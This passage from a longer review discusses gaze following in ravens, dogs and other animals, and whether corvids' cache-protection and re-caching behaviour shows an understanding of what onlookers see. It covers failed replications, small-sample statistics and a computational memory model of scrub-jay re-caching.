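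Schloegl, Kotrschal and Bugnyar point out in *Modifying the object-choice task* that chimpanzees, too, follow gaze around barriers but usually fail to use it to find food. Common marmosets, small South American monkeys, followed an experimenter's gaze to the correct container and still didn't find the food. So an animal can follow a gaze to the right place without treating the gaze as information about what is there.

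If a raven goes behind a barrier because it thinks "she sees something there", we might expect it to use the same thought when she stares at a cup. Whiten's intervening variable would predict this transfer, since one internal state would guide several responses. The ravens' failure to make the transfer suggests that their gaze following is more specialised, or at least that it can work without a general understanding of seeing.

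However, the failure is weak evidence that ravens lack such a grasp. A person looking at a closed cup sees the cup but not the food inside. To benefit from her look, the raven would have to think that she knows what the cup contains and is trying to help, which would be strange for a competitor. Chimpanzees do better when the food is in a tube or behind a screen, where the experimenter can see it while giving the cue but the chimpanzee can't. This fits the idea that chimpanzees consider what the experimenter can see, although there are other explanations.

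Some animals show the opposite pattern, using a person's cues to find food but showing little or no gaze following. Young domestic pigs can find food by using the direction of a person's head and body, but they don't follow head direction into the distance. Jackdaws showed only weak signs of gaze following in an experiment by Schloegl and colleagues, but in another experiment they found food when a familiar person looked back and forth between them and the container. Clark's nutcrackers learned to use a similar cue. An animal can learn that food tends to be in the container a person faces, so success in an object-choice task doesn't show that the animal attributes seeing to the person either.

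Checking back may be more informative. Some animals follow a gaze, find nothing interesting and look back at the demonstrator, as if they had expected the demonstrator to be looking at something. Chimpanzees and bonobos checked back more often when an opaque barrier stood between the experimenter and the target than when the barrier had a window through which both ape and experimenter could see the target. They might have been checking whether the experimenter was about to look somewhere else, but that alone doesn't explain why the window mattered. Zeiträg and colleagues list checking back in emus, rheas, tinamous and red junglefowl but give no result for any corvid.

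### Dogs follow gaze best when food is involved

Dogs show almost the opposite pattern to ravens. They use a person's gaze to find hidden food better than any primate tested, but they often fail to follow it when there is no food. For example, Agnetta and colleagues reported in 2000 that dogs did not spontaneously follow a person's gaze into the distance.

Later work showed that dogs can follow gaze into the distance under the right conditions. Huber and Lonardo credit the first evidence to a 2015 experiment by Wallis and colleagues with 145 Border collies. A follow-up found that pet dogs followed gaze this way reliably only if the person worked hard to get their attention, with eye contact, repeated calls and repeated shifts of gaze.

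Dogs may follow human gaze less often than wolves because they find it difficult to look away from a human face. Even brief training to seek eye contact disrupted dogs' gaze following. In a comparison of dogs and wolves living in packs, the wolves followed human gaze more often, but both followed their packmates' gaze at similar rates. Eye-contact training can't be the whole explanation, because Range and Virányi's wolves also had it every day and still followed human gaze at 14 weeks.

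The main evidence on gaze following around barriers is a 2014 experiment by Met, Miklósi and Lakatos, described in Scientific American's *Dogs Follow the Gaze of Humans, Especially When There’s Food Involved*. Owners led 20 pet dogs around a room and lifted pots to show them hidden food, which the dogs ate. When the dogs came back, an experimenter stood between two barriers and stared at one barrier for 30 seconds while the owner held the dog. Another 20 dogs took the same test without finding food first.

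Of the dogs that had found food, 80% looked in the direction of the experimenter's stare, compared with 55% of the others, a difference of five dogs that could be chance. Looking towards a barrier is also easier than looking behind it. Catala, Mang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following* that about a third of dogs followed the experimenter's gaze around the barrier, and that dogs without the food experience did not. They also wrote that nobody had formally tested dogs for geometrical gaze following, so they evidently did not consider the 2014 result conclusive.

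The results for the main species, mostly from Zeiträg and colleagues' review, look like this. A dash means that the review gives no result.

| Animal | Follows gaze into the distance | Follows gaze around a barrier | Uses gaze to find hidden food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rook | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jackdaw | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Yes, with moving cues from a familiar person |
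| Wolf | Yes | Yes | – |
| Dog | Mainly after a person gets its attention | Some dogs, when expecting food | Yes |

A dog could pass the barrier test without working out what the experimenter can see. It might turn towards the barrier she was staring at and then search there because it had just learned that food in this room was hidden under things. Ruling this out would require a task in which the dog has to consider how the barrier affects her view.

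MacLean and colleagues used such a task with pointing. They first confirmed that dogs heed which way a person faces. Forty dogs obeyed a command to sit in 56% of trials when the experimenter faced them and in 29% when her back was turned. When two people pointed to different cups at the same time, one facing the dog and one facing away, the dogs followed the one facing them in 58% of trials. This preference was no stronger in the second half of the session than in the first, which suggests that the dogs did not learn it during the session, even though the person facing them always pointed to the food and the other to an empty cup.

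MacLean and colleagues ran three experiments with vague pointing and barriers. In two of them, the dogs did not favour the container that the person could see, although they only had to work out that the barrier blocked her view. Children begin to combine what they know about a person's view with that person's gestures by 12 to 14 months, and MacLean and colleagues conclude that dogs may not do this in the same way.

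## Hiding food where a watcher cannot see it, and the failed replications

If a jay can tell what a rival sees, it can use that ability to bury food out of the rival's sight. To test whether jays do this, researchers usually offer a jay two places to cache and record which it uses when another jay is watching and when it is alone. The trials without a watcher are essential because jays may prefer sheltered spots for other reasons. For example, wild Eurasian jays seem to cache near bushes and trees, which might hide the jays from rivals or just be landmarks that help them find the food again.

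### Shade, distance, screens and quiet

Dally, Emery and Clayton (2004), in *Cache protection strategies by western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, tested whether scrub-jays use poor light to conceal their caching. Each jay could cache in a shaded or a well-lit tray, and the jays favoured the shaded one when another jay was watching.

In three experiments, Dally, Emery and Clayton gave scrub-jays wax worms to hide (*Cache protection strategies by western scrub-jays, Aphelocoma californica*, 2005). In the first, the jays could cache close to another jay or further away. They preferred the distant site when the other jay was watching, but used both sites equally when a screen blocked its view. In the second, they mostly chose sites that were both distant and out of view, and they repeatedly moved the worms they had hidden in view, which may have confused the onlooker. In the third, both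 sites were equally far away. The jays mainly used the one out of view when another jay was watching, and used both equally when alone.

In the first experiment, distance mattered to the jays only when the onlooker had a clear view. But a screen that blocks the onlooker's view presumably also hides the onlooker from the jay, so the result fits an egocentric strategy too. Legg and Clayton raise the same problem with a full-height barrier that Dally's team used, since a jay caching behind it couldn't see the onlooker either. The jays didn't spend more time behind one barrier than another, so they weren't simply avoiding the sight of other jays, but they may still have preferred not to see them while caching.

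Experiments with noise are harder to explain this way. In *Western scrub-jays conceal auditory information when competitors can hear but cannot see*, Stulp, Emery and colleagues (2009) gave scrub-jays a tray of small pebbles, noisy to dig in, and a quieter tray. The jays kept the noise down when a competitor could hear but not see them. Eurasian jays also choose the quieter material when another jay is present but out of sight. A jay that responded only to whether it could see its rival would have no reason to be quiet.

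Ravens wait for rivals to leave before hiding food. This is harder to measure, because a bird that hides nothing may just not want to cache. Eurasian jays cache less in front of a dominant bird, so Legg and Clayton used both dominant and subordinate onlookers where they could.

Not every corvid uses all these tactics. Tornick, Rushia and Gibson (2015) report in *Clark's nutcrackers (Nucifraga columbiana) are sensitive to distance, but not lighting* that nutcrackers cached further away when another nutcracker was present but showed no preference for dim light. An earlier experiment found no preference for distance, even though the nutcrackers lost the food they hid near the other bird. We might expect an animal that understood seeing in general to use darkness as well as distance, so these results suggest a more specific habit. But the indoor lighting may not have dimmed the nutcrackers' view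 enough to matter.

### Keeping away from rivals

A jay that caches far from an onlooker may be avoiding the other bird rather than protecting its food. Eurasian jays are territorial and tolerate each other poorly, so a jay might prefer to keep its distance whether or not it is caching. It would then cache more food at the distant site because it spent more time there. In *Caching at a distance*, Legg, Ostojić and Clayton (2016) tested this explanation with seven Eurasian jays.

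Each jay could cache peanuts in a compartment next to a dominant jay or in one further away. When the dominant jay was there, the median number cached was zero in the near compartment and four in the far one. When the jays were alone, the medians were three and seven. The jays also spent more time in the far compartment when the dominant jay was watching, as would be expected if they were simply avoiding it.

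A few months later, the same jays got powdered peanuts, which they could eat but not cache. This time they did not move away from the onlooker. They ate a median of 20% of the powder in the far compartment when the dominant jay was watching and 38% when they were alone, but the difference was not reliable. So the jays kept their distance only when they had food they could cache. Ravens also cache far from other ravens but don't keep away from them while eating or bathing.

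These results are good evidence that caching at a distance is a form of cache protection. They are weaker evidence that the jays think about what the onlooker can see, since a jay following a rule against burying food near other jays would do the same.

### A tray in view and a tray out of view

For the 2014 experiment, Legg and Clayton built a T-shaped barrier with a caching tray behind each arm. One arm was transparent, so an onlooker in the next compartment could see the tray behind it. The other arm and the stem were opaque and hid the second tray. The barrier was only 25 centimetres high, so the caching jay could see the onlooker from either tray. This was an improvement on the full-height barrier, but a jay that lowered its head to bury a peanut behind the opaque arm would presumably lose sight of the onlooker for a moment.

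Eight jays started the experiment, but two were dropped because they had still not got used to the barrier after three months. The remaining six put a larger share of their caches in the out-of-view tray when another jay was watching than when they were alone, with a p-value of 0.03. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if being watched made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

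Legg and Clayton used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. This was defensible because they had a clear prediction, but the result depends on that choice. Their test compares the real data with all 64 ways of swapping the "watched" and "alone" labels for six birds. A p-value of 0.03 means that only two of the 64 arrangements favoured the prediction at least as strongly as the real data did. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would have given about 0.06.

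The jays also hid very few peanuts, with a median of two and a half per trial. When a bird hides only two or three, putting one in the other tray changes its score by a half or a third.

### Hiding the food that the onlooker doesn't want

A jay that can't hide the location of its caches could still choose food that the onlooker is unlikely to steal. Jays that have eaten their fill of one food lose interest in it for a while but still want other foods. Ostojić and colleagues first confirmed that this affects what jays steal. Ten California scrub-jays and six Eurasian jays watched a person hide two foods and then had a chance to steal them. Their preference shifted away from whichever food they had just eaten.

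In the caching experiment, nine scrub-jays and seven Eurasian jays could hide two foods while another jay watched. If the onlooker had just filled up on one food, the cachers shifted towards hiding that food (p = 0.006). This would be a sensible precaution, and it might suggest that the jays had watched the onlooker eat and worked out what it would want next.

But the jays did the same when they had not seen the onlooker's meal (p = 0.003), and the size of the shift did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Ostojić and colleagues therefore suggest that the cachers responded to how the onlooker behaved while they were caching. The onlooker might have paid less attention to the food it had just eaten, and the cachers could have hidden more of that food without knowing what the onlooker wanted.

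This shows that the jays could have protected their food without such an idea. It doesn't prove that they lacked one, because people also judge what others want from how they behave. The result is also less secure for Eurasian jays than for the two species together. When researchers later reanalysed the Eurasian jays alone, the effect was significant only when the cachers had seen the meal.

### Five experiments that found no effect

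These results suggested that jays respond both to what an onlooker can see and to what it wants. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether jays can combine the two, protecting food only when an onlooker can see it and wants it. The team included Clayton, who had worked on both earlier experiments, and Ostojić, who had led the second.

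In Experiment 1, a jay watched an onlooker eat its fill of peanuts or macadamia nuts. The jay was then given one kind of nut to hide in the two trays behind the T-shaped barrier. It was expected to favour the out-of-view tray more strongly when it had the nut that the onlooker still wanted. In Experiment 2, the jay had both kinds of nut but only one tray, behind either a transparent or an opaque barrier. When the barrier was transparent, the jay was expected to hide more of the nut that the onlooker had just eaten.

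The jays did neither, so Amodio and colleagues tested the original effects again. Experiment 3 was a shortened version of the 2014 barrier experiment, and Experiment 4 repeated it with the original design. Experiment 5 tested whether the transparent barrier in Experiment 2 had disrupted the response to the onlooker's meal. The team registered its plans for Experiments 4 and 5 before running the tests.

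The table gives the comparisons closest to the original findings. Each uses data from seven birds.

| Experiment | Share measured | Median shares | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caches out of view | 0.17 with food the onlooker wanted, 0.50 with food it had just eaten | 0.21 |
| 2, transparent barrier | Peanuts among all caches | 0.33 after the onlooker ate peanuts, 0.50 after it ate macadamias | 0.83 |
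| 3 | Caches out of view | 0.71 when watched, 0.54 when alone | 0.59, one-tailed |
| 4 | Caches out of view | 0.50 when watched, 0.44 when alone | 0.56, one-tailed |
| 5, no barrier | Peanuts among all caches | 0.12 after the onlooker ate peanuts, 0.25 after it ate macadamias | 0.91, one-tailed |

In Experiments 1, 2 and 5, the medians in the table differed in the opposite direction to the one predicted. With the transparent barrier, Experiment 5 showed a slight difference in the predicted direction, at 0.17 and 0.10, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The team also analysed every experiment using the difference between the two counts instead of proportions, and again found nothing significant.

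The birds in Experiment 3 did not change their behaviour consistently when watched, although the medians appear to support the original finding. The test compares each bird with itself, and its one-tailed p-value was 0.59. This means that if being watched made no difference, 59% of such experiments would still favour the prediction at least as strongly as this one did.

### Why the effects may have disappeared

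Amodio and colleagues suggest that their experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and that the original experiments may have overestimated it, which is likely when small experiments get published mainly if they succeed. They know of another, unpublished attempt to repeat the result about the onlooker's meal, and it also failed.

The birds may also have changed. They were about five years older than in the original experiments and had taken part in many caching tests. The onlooker in these tests can never reach the food, and the cacher later finds its caches intact, so a jay may learn that onlookers in the laboratory are harmless. The jays also had a safer option, because they could hide nuts in the aviary. They often carried nuts there from the test compartment, some in a throat pouch. In an earlier experiment, scrub-jays stopped caching in a place where they lost their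 food if a safe place became available straight afterwards.

This explanation is plausible, but it fits some results better than others. *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, a commentary by Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), describes the new experiments as using the same individuals as the old ones, but this is mostly untrue for the T-shaped barrier. According to Amodio and colleagues' list of birds, only one of the six jays whose caching Legg and Clayton analysed reached the test in Experiment 4, and none took part in Experiments 1 and 3. The other birds came from a second colony, which was not used in the 2014 experiment.

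So the original birds losing interest can't be the main reason the barrier result failed to replicate. The second colony could still have learned from other caching tests that onlookers were harmless. But Amodio and colleagues suggest that jays might be most motivated to protect their food when they first encounter a new set-up. Experiment 1 was apparently the second colony's first test with the T-shaped barrier, after two practice trials, yet these jays showed no preference for the out-of-view tray.

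The explanation fits the findings about the onlooker's meal better, because four of the seven original Eurasian jays took part again in Experiment 5. Male Eurasian jays have also kept adjusting what they feed their mates to what the mates have recently eaten, with the same males doing so in several experiments. Courtship gives them a continuing reason to pay attention, which they lack when an onlooker never steals.

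Zeiträg and Jacobs also mention ageing and learning, along with unpublished negative results, small samples and inconsistent methods across the field. eLife's editors, who published the experiments, called the replication attempts rigorous. Clayton worked on both the original findings and the failed replications, so it is also hard to blame the failures on hostile or inexperienced researchers.

### What seven birds can show

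The simplest test for an experiment like this is the sign test, which counts how many birds changed in each direction and ignores by how much. Suppose seven jays each cache once while watched and once alone. If being watched makes no difference, each jay is as likely to hide a larger share out of view when watched as when alone. There are then 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of results. In one of them all seven jays change in the predicted direction, and in seven of them exactly six do. Doubling these numbers to allow for equally strong results in the opposite direction gives:

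```
7 of 7 jays:  p = 2 × 1/128        = 0.016
6 of 7 jays:  p = 2 × (1 + 7)/128  = 0.125
```

A single jay that doesn't follow the pattern is therefore enough to make the result non-significant. The Wilcoxon test, which Amodio and colleagues used, also accounts for the size of each change. With that test, the result can still be significant if one jay in seven is an exception, but only if that bird's change is one of the two smallest.

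If the tactic is real but imperfect, each jay might have an 80% chance of hiding a larger share out of view when watched. All seven would then do so in about 21% of experiments (0.8⁷), and the sign test would miss the effect in the other 79%. Five independent experiments would all miss it about 31% of the time. Researchers would need 20 jays to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Amodio and colleagues had 14, and no other laboratory kept Eurasian jays at the time. More trials with each bird would help, as long as the birds didn't learn from them that onlookers were harmless.

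Positive results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect. In this example, every significant result in the right direction comes from an experiment in which all seven jays used the tactic. A reader who saw only those experiments would think that jays always use it, when the true figure is 80%. A second experiment of the same size would again have only a 21% chance of a positive result, so a failed replication is unsurprising even when the effect is real.

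Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, warn that because published effects are probably too large, researchers should not expect results with p-values just below the significance threshold to replicate consistently, even when experiments are repeated as exactly as possible. Legg and Clayton's one-tailed p-value of 0.03 is such a result. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, by Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), adds that small and unusual samples also make it hard to generalise or to compare groups of animals. This applies to comparisons between species, such as nutcrackers and scrub-jays, and between two colonies of the same species.

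A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect, which a non-significant result alone cannot. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* reports a Bayes factor for an experiment in which nine scrub-jays chose between a tray in view of a screen and one behind an opaque barrier. The screen showed another jay, an empty cage or a gently swinging rope. The jays' choice of tray did not differ reliably between the videos, and the data were about 3.6 times as likely if the videos made no difference as if they did.

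That is only moderate evidence, and the researchers took it to suggest that video may be a poor substitute for a live onlooker. The jay on the screen was about seven centimetres tall, and birds may see flicker where people see smooth movement. However, the experiment had no live onlooker for comparison, so these jays might not have hidden their food from a real bird either.

Amodio and colleagues recommend that researchers check that an effect appears in their own animals before testing anything that depends on it. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, uncertainty and progress in comparative cognition*, is less hopeful about what replications can settle, because the field has so much theoretical uncertainty that their results are often as open to interpretation as the originals. With the Eurasian jays, for example, the only way to check that a bird is motivated to protect its food is to see it do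 so. When it doesn't, nobody can tell whether it was unable to or saw no need.

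## Moving food after being watched

When a jay re-caches food after an onlooker has left, researchers can rule out the onlooker's eyes and posture as cues, which they can't do when a jay chooses between two trays in front of another bird. If the jay treats its food differently because another jay was there earlier, it must be using something it carried over from the caching session.

### Caching with and without a witness

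Emery and Clayton's 2001 experiment used 21 hand-raised scrub-jays, which a later correction by the same researchers confirms were western scrub-jays. The birds formed three groups of seven that differed in what they had done in an earlier experiment. The first tests used seven jays that had watched another jay hide food and had then stolen it. Each trial went like this:

1. The jay went without food overnight. In the morning it had 15 minutes with a bowl of 50 wax worms and an ice-cube tray filled with sand, in which it could cache them.
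2. Another jay sat in the next cage. In some trials it had a clear view of the cacher, and in others a towel blocked its view completely.
3. The experimenters took away the tray and any worms that the jay had not hidden.
4. Three hours later the jay got its tray back, together with an unfamiliar one. It had ten minutes to dig up its worms, which it could eat or re-cache. The other jay could never see this stage.

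Each jay cached worms in three trials with another jay watching and three in private, first in Davis, California, in July 2000 and again in Cambridge the following winter. In Davis, the jays re-cached 44% of the worms they dug up after being watched, and 6% after caching in private. In Cambridge, the figures were 28% and 8%. After being watched, the jays mostly moved the worms to new places, which the onlooker could not have known about.

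The jays linked the earlier presence of an onlooker to a particular tray, rather than moving food after any recent company. Emery and Clayton let the same seven jays fill two trays in a row, one in front of another jay and one in private, in either order. Three hours later the jays got both trays back at once. They had hidden about the same number of worms in each, but they re-cached 45% of those they dug up from the watched tray and only 4% of those from the private one.

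However, the towel also hid the onlooker from the jay, so an egocentric strategy could explain this result too. The jays may have remembered only that they could see another bird while they filled a tray.

### Jays that had stolen and jays that had not

Emery and Clayton used the other two groups to test which past experience matters. One group had often watched other jays cache but had never stolen their food. The other had heard a jay caching but not seen it, and had then been able to steal what it hid. The table shows the share of recovered worms that each group re-cached.

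| Earlier experience | After an onlooker watched | After caching in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (Davis) | 44% | 6% |
| Watched and stole (Cambridge) | 28% | 8% |
| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched but never stole | 10% | 6% |

Both groups of jays with experience of stealing re-cached more after being watched. The jays that had never stolen hardly re-cached at all, and being watched made no statistically significant difference to how much they did.

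All the statistical tests compared each group with itself. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another does not show that the groups differ, so the main claim was not tested directly. The published averages suggest that it would have passed a direct test. After being watched, the jays that had stolen without watching re-cached 34 percentage points more than those that had never stolen, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. The gap is smaller for the jays that had both watched and stolen, at about twice its standard error in Cambridge.

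The groups differed in more than stealing. The jays that had never stolen had also served as the onlookers in the earlier tests, so they had spent many sessions watching another bird hide food that they could never reach. They may have learned from this that a jay in the next cage is no threat. The experiment also lacked a group that had neither watched nor stolen. Both Clayton and colleagues, in their 2006 review of scrub-jay foresight, and Veit and colleagues, nearly 20 years later, cite only this experiment, which had seven birds per group, for the claim that stealing matters.

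### Experience projection

In 2001 Emery and Clayton suggested that the jays related their own experience of stealing to the risk that another bird would steal from them. They later called this experience projection, which means using one's own past experience to infer what another sees or will do. A jay that has raided a tray would expect an onlooker to do the same, and would therefore move its food. Clayton and colleagues describe experience projection as a form of theory of mind and say that nobody has shown it in any great ape other than humans.

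The researchers give two reasons for rejecting simpler explanations. If re-caching were innate, jays that had never stolen food would do it too, but they did not. And the jays could not have learned it through reward, because they never had a chance to dig up anything they had re-cached.

The first argument overlooks that an inherited response can lie dormant until some experience triggers it, and stealing might be that experience. The second argument is strong against learning during the experiment but weaker against earlier learning, since all the jays had taken part in previous caching studies. But the three groups had the same history of hiding and recovering food, so that history can't explain why only some groups re-cached.

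The jays that stole without watching are hard to explain by experience projection. They had heard another jay caching and found its food without having seen where it put it. If they expected others to do as they had done, they should have worried about any jay within earshot. In the private trials another jay was within earshot, behind a towel, yet they re-cached only 9% of the worms from those trials, compared with 44% when the other jay could see. Their own thefts could not have taught them that watching makes theft easier, so they must have known this from somewhere else. Stealing may have triggered a response to onlookers rather than given the jays a model of what an onlooker would do.

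Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, also find it puzzling that these birds protected their food. They now describe experience projection as simulation, in which an animal uses its memory of being in a situation to predict another's behaviour, instead of reasoning from cues such as a line of sight. In their example, a person who has been frightened by a toy snake springing out of a box stops a friend from opening the box but might let an enemy open it. The memory is equally unpleasant in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference on its own.

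Emery and Clayton argue that simulation avoids the usual objections about behaviour reading because it doesn't depend on noticing links between individuals, cues and objects. This seems wrong for the jays. A jay still needs a cue to start the simulation, here the sight of another jay during caching, and a direct link from that cue to re-caching would produce the same behaviour. The snake example is persuasive because friend and enemy are treated differently. The 2001 experiment had no such comparison, though a later experiment varied the onlooker.

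### Remembering which jay was watching

*Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When* (Dally, Emery and Clayton, 2006) tested whether scrub-jays remember who saw them cache food. Some onlookers are more likely to steal it than others. In a news report on the study, Emily Sohn explains that high-ranking jays often steal from lower-ranking ones, low-ranking jays never steal from higher-ranking ones, and mates let each other raid their caches.

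One part of the study varied the onlooker's rank. Nine jays could cache worms in a tray near the next cage or in one further away, in front of a dominant jay, a subordinate jay, or in private. According to the summary in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012), the jays preferred the far tray whenever they had an onlooker. Later, when alone, they re-cached a larger share of their worms if the onlooker had been dominant. After being watched, they seemed to re-cache mainly from the near tray, but there were too few data for a statistical test.

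In another part of the study, the jays filled one tray in front of one onlooker and a second tray in front of a different one. When one of these onlookers was present again at recovery, the jays mainly moved food from the tray that onlooker had seen them fill. Clayton told the radio programme Science Update that a jay moves its food once if it is alone at recovery, several times if the original onlooker is there, apparently to confuse that bird, and not at all if a new jay is there. Susan Milius likewise reported in Science News that the jays used elaborate ruses when the original onlooker was back.

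In this part of the study, an onlooker was present when the jay made its decision, so the jay might have responded to visible cues. An onlooker that knows where food is might stare at the right tray, and the jay could simply respond to the stare. Dally and colleagues looked for this and found no evidence that the onlooker's behaviour prompted the jay's tactics. The study used few birds, so this result makes cueing less likely but does not rule it out.

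If the onlookers' behavior did not reveal which tray they had seen being filled, the jays must have remembered which bird went with which tray, which is more than the 2001 experiment required them to remember. This memory need not include what the onlooker knows, because seeing a particular jay could remind the cacher of the tray it was filling when it last saw that jay. But this doesn't explain why a jay moves food when alone and leaves it in place in front of a newcomer, since neither situation involves a familiar onlooker. The jay would also need a habit of not digging up food in front of strangers. Keeping track of what others know would explain all three responses, since moving food in front of an ignorant bird would reveal it.

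According to *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*, a summary of the study, the researchers said that keeping track of onlookers does not require a humanlike theory of mind. They thought it might come from reasoning about future risk, or from inherited tendencies combined with specialised learning.

### A learned rule

Penn and Povinelli, who raise the logical problem against all such findings, offer a simpler account, in which the jays have learned to re-cache food if another bird was watching. *After 150 years of watching* (2022) compares this account with the perspective-taking one and notes that both rely on the same experiences of caching and being robbed. The two accounts differ on what the jay learns from those experiences.

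The rule easily explains the difference between watched and private trials. To explain the two-tray version, it has to be specific to particular trays, and to explain the 2006 results, it also has to be specific to particular onlookers. A jay could follow any of these versions of the rule without representing seeing.

It is hard to say where these jays learned the rule. The experimenters fed them powdered food between tests so that they couldn't cache outside the experiments, so they had few chances to learn that food hidden in front of other birds disappears. The rule also doesn't explain why a jay's own stealing should matter. A jay that steals learns that a tray filled by another bird contains food, but it would have to be robbed to learn that its own food is at risk when others watch.

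Van der Vaart and colleagues raise another difficulty. To learn to re-cache the food it hid nearest to an onlooker, a jay would have to remember how far each cache was from the onlooker and connect this with how often caches vanished. But distance probably makes little difference to theft in a small aviary, where an onlooker can see everything fairly well.

### The stress-and-memory model

Van der Vaart and colleagues tried to explain re-caching without theory of mind or a long list of rules. They wrote a computer program, a "virtual bird", and ran it through simplified versions of the 2001 and 2006 experiments. They proposed that stress makes jays want to cache more in general, and that moving food is one result of this rather than an attempt to protect particular items.

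The virtual bird's decisions depend on the strength of its memories. It stores a memory for each kind of event at each site: caching there, searching there successfully, and searching there in vain. Repeating an event strengthens the memory, and time weakens it. The calculation comes from ACT-R, a model of human memory. In outline, the program works like this:

```
Strength of a memory    A = sum of t^(-d) over every time the event happened
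Where to cache          C = O - (strength of memories of caching there) + noise
Where to search         R = F - (strength of memories of searching there) + noise
Noise                   n * ln((1 - r) / r)
Safety risk             S = A_failed / (A_failed + A_successful)
```

In the first line, *t* is the number of steps since the event, counting each act of caching or searching as one step, and *d* is the decay rate, set at 0.2. An event five steps ago contributes 5^(-0.2), or 0.72. If the same event also happened 20 steps ago, that adds 0.55, making 1.27. ACT-R takes the logarithm of this sum. The formula here omits the logarithm because it can be negative, and the safety risk works as a proportion only if the strengths are positive. Hours outside the sessions don't count towards *t*, because scrub-jays seem to remember their caches accurately for several days.

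During caching, the bird picks the site with the highest value of *C*, avoiding sites where it remembers caching already. *O* represents its dislike of caching near an onlooker. This is the only rule that the jay in the model has learned beforehand. *O* is -1.25 for the near tray when a dominant bird is watching, -0.5 when a subordinate is watching, and 0 otherwise. The noise term makes the choice imperfect. Its *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, and its *n* is 0.3.

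An onlooker also makes the virtual bird likely to dig up a worm it has just buried and put it somewhere else. The chance is 0.6 in the simulation of the 2001 experiment. In the simulation of the 2006 experiment, it is 0.8 with a dominant onlooker and 0.4 with a subordinate one. At the 0.6 setting, the bird moved each worm 1.29 times on average while an onlooker was present, close to the 1.2 reported for real jays.

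At recovery, the bird is alone and searches the site with the highest value of *R*. This value is higher where the bird has a stronger memory of caching food (*F*) and lower where it has just searched. When it finds a worm, it calculates the tray's safety risk (*S*) from its memories of failed and successful searches there, counting only searches at or next to its own cache sites. If *S* is above 0.6, it re-caches the worm.

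Suppose a bird's memories of failed searches in a tray have a total strength of 1.8 and its memories of successful searches a total of 1.0. Then *S* = 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.0) = 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the bird re-caches the worm it has just found. If the total for failed searches were 1.4, *S* would be 0.58 and the bird would not re-cache the worm. To exceed the threshold, memories of failure have to outweigh memories of success by more than three to two.

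### Re-caching with no memory of the onlooker

The virtual bird never stores any information about who was present. An onlooker still affects what it does hours later, through a chain of side effects:

1. The onlooker causes stress, so the bird moves some worms several times during the caching session.
2. Each move leaves behind a memory of caching at a site that is now empty.
3. Later, alone, the bird searches some of these empty sites and finds nothing.
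4. The failures raise the safety risk, so the bird re-caches worms that it finds afterwards.

A bird that hides five worms and moves each one 1.29 times on average has cached about 11 times in all, so up to six of the sites it remembers are empty. A bird that caches five worms in private remembers five sites and should find a worm in each, apart from errors caused by the noise.

The same mechanism makes the bird re-cache more after a dominant onlooker, because a dominant bird causes more moves. It also explains why the bird moves a larger share of its food from the near tray. The bird avoided that tray while caching, so it holds fewer worms, more searches fail, and the safety risk goes up. The model could also account for another finding without any concept of exposure. Clayton and colleagues report that scrub-jays with an onlooker put about 20% of their food in a well-lit tray and about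 25% in a tray in full view, and later re-cached mainly from these exposed trays, which were also the emptier ones.

The simulated birds re-cached more after an onlooker had been present, both in separate trials (p = 0.03) and when they got the two trays back together (p = 0.02). They also re-cached more after a dominant onlooker than after a subordinate one (p = 0.02).

The model shows that a bird can behave as if it remembered being watched even if it doesn't remember. But part of the model's success comes from how it was set up. Van der Vaart and colleagues chose the values for decay, noise and the re-caching threshold to match the real birds, though they used the same values for both experiments and found that moderate changes made little difference. They also set the dominant onlooker to cause more immediate re-caching than the subordinate, so the effect of rank at recovery partly follows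 from that assumption. The recovery rules determine whether the bird re-caches a worm but not where, so they don't explain why the real jays preferred new places.

The assumption that stress makes jays cache more around other birds is also uncertain. It fits the first round of the 2001 experiment, in which jays cached more worms when another jay watched. The jays didn't do this reliably in Cambridge, and neither did the other two groups. Ravens and several other corvids often cache less around other birds.

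### Stress and the experience of stealing

The basic model doesn't explain why only jays that had stolen re-cached. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest an explanation that is compatible with the model. Scrub-jays may not normally find an onlooker in the next cage threatening, because it can't reach their food. But a jay that has stolen has had another bird's tray put into its cage, so it knows that trays can move between cages. Only such a jay would find the onlooker stressful, and the stress would lead it to re-cache.

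This explanation fits the jays that stole without watching, since it depends on a jay having received another bird's tray, not on how it found the food there. It also fits the jays that only watched, which had never received another bird's tray. But it differs less from experience projection than it seems to. The thief knows that it received another bird's tray. To feel threatened, it has to expect that another bird might receive its own, which means applying its experience with the roles reversed. It may do this through a crude association between neighbours and moving trays, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it does.

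### What the model predicts

Van der Vaart and colleagues listed four predictions, which make their account easier to test than most:

- Jays that re-cache more at recovery should already have re-cached more during the caching session.
- At recovery, jays should start re-caching only after several failed searches.
- Jays should re-cache a larger share of the food in emptier trays, even if an experimenter is the reason the trays are emptier.
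- Any kind of stress should increase re-caching, whether or not another bird has been involved. Removing some caches before returning the tray should do it.

The first prediction is essential because without extra moves during caching, no false memories would form to cause problems later. Most experiments had not reported whether these moves occurred.

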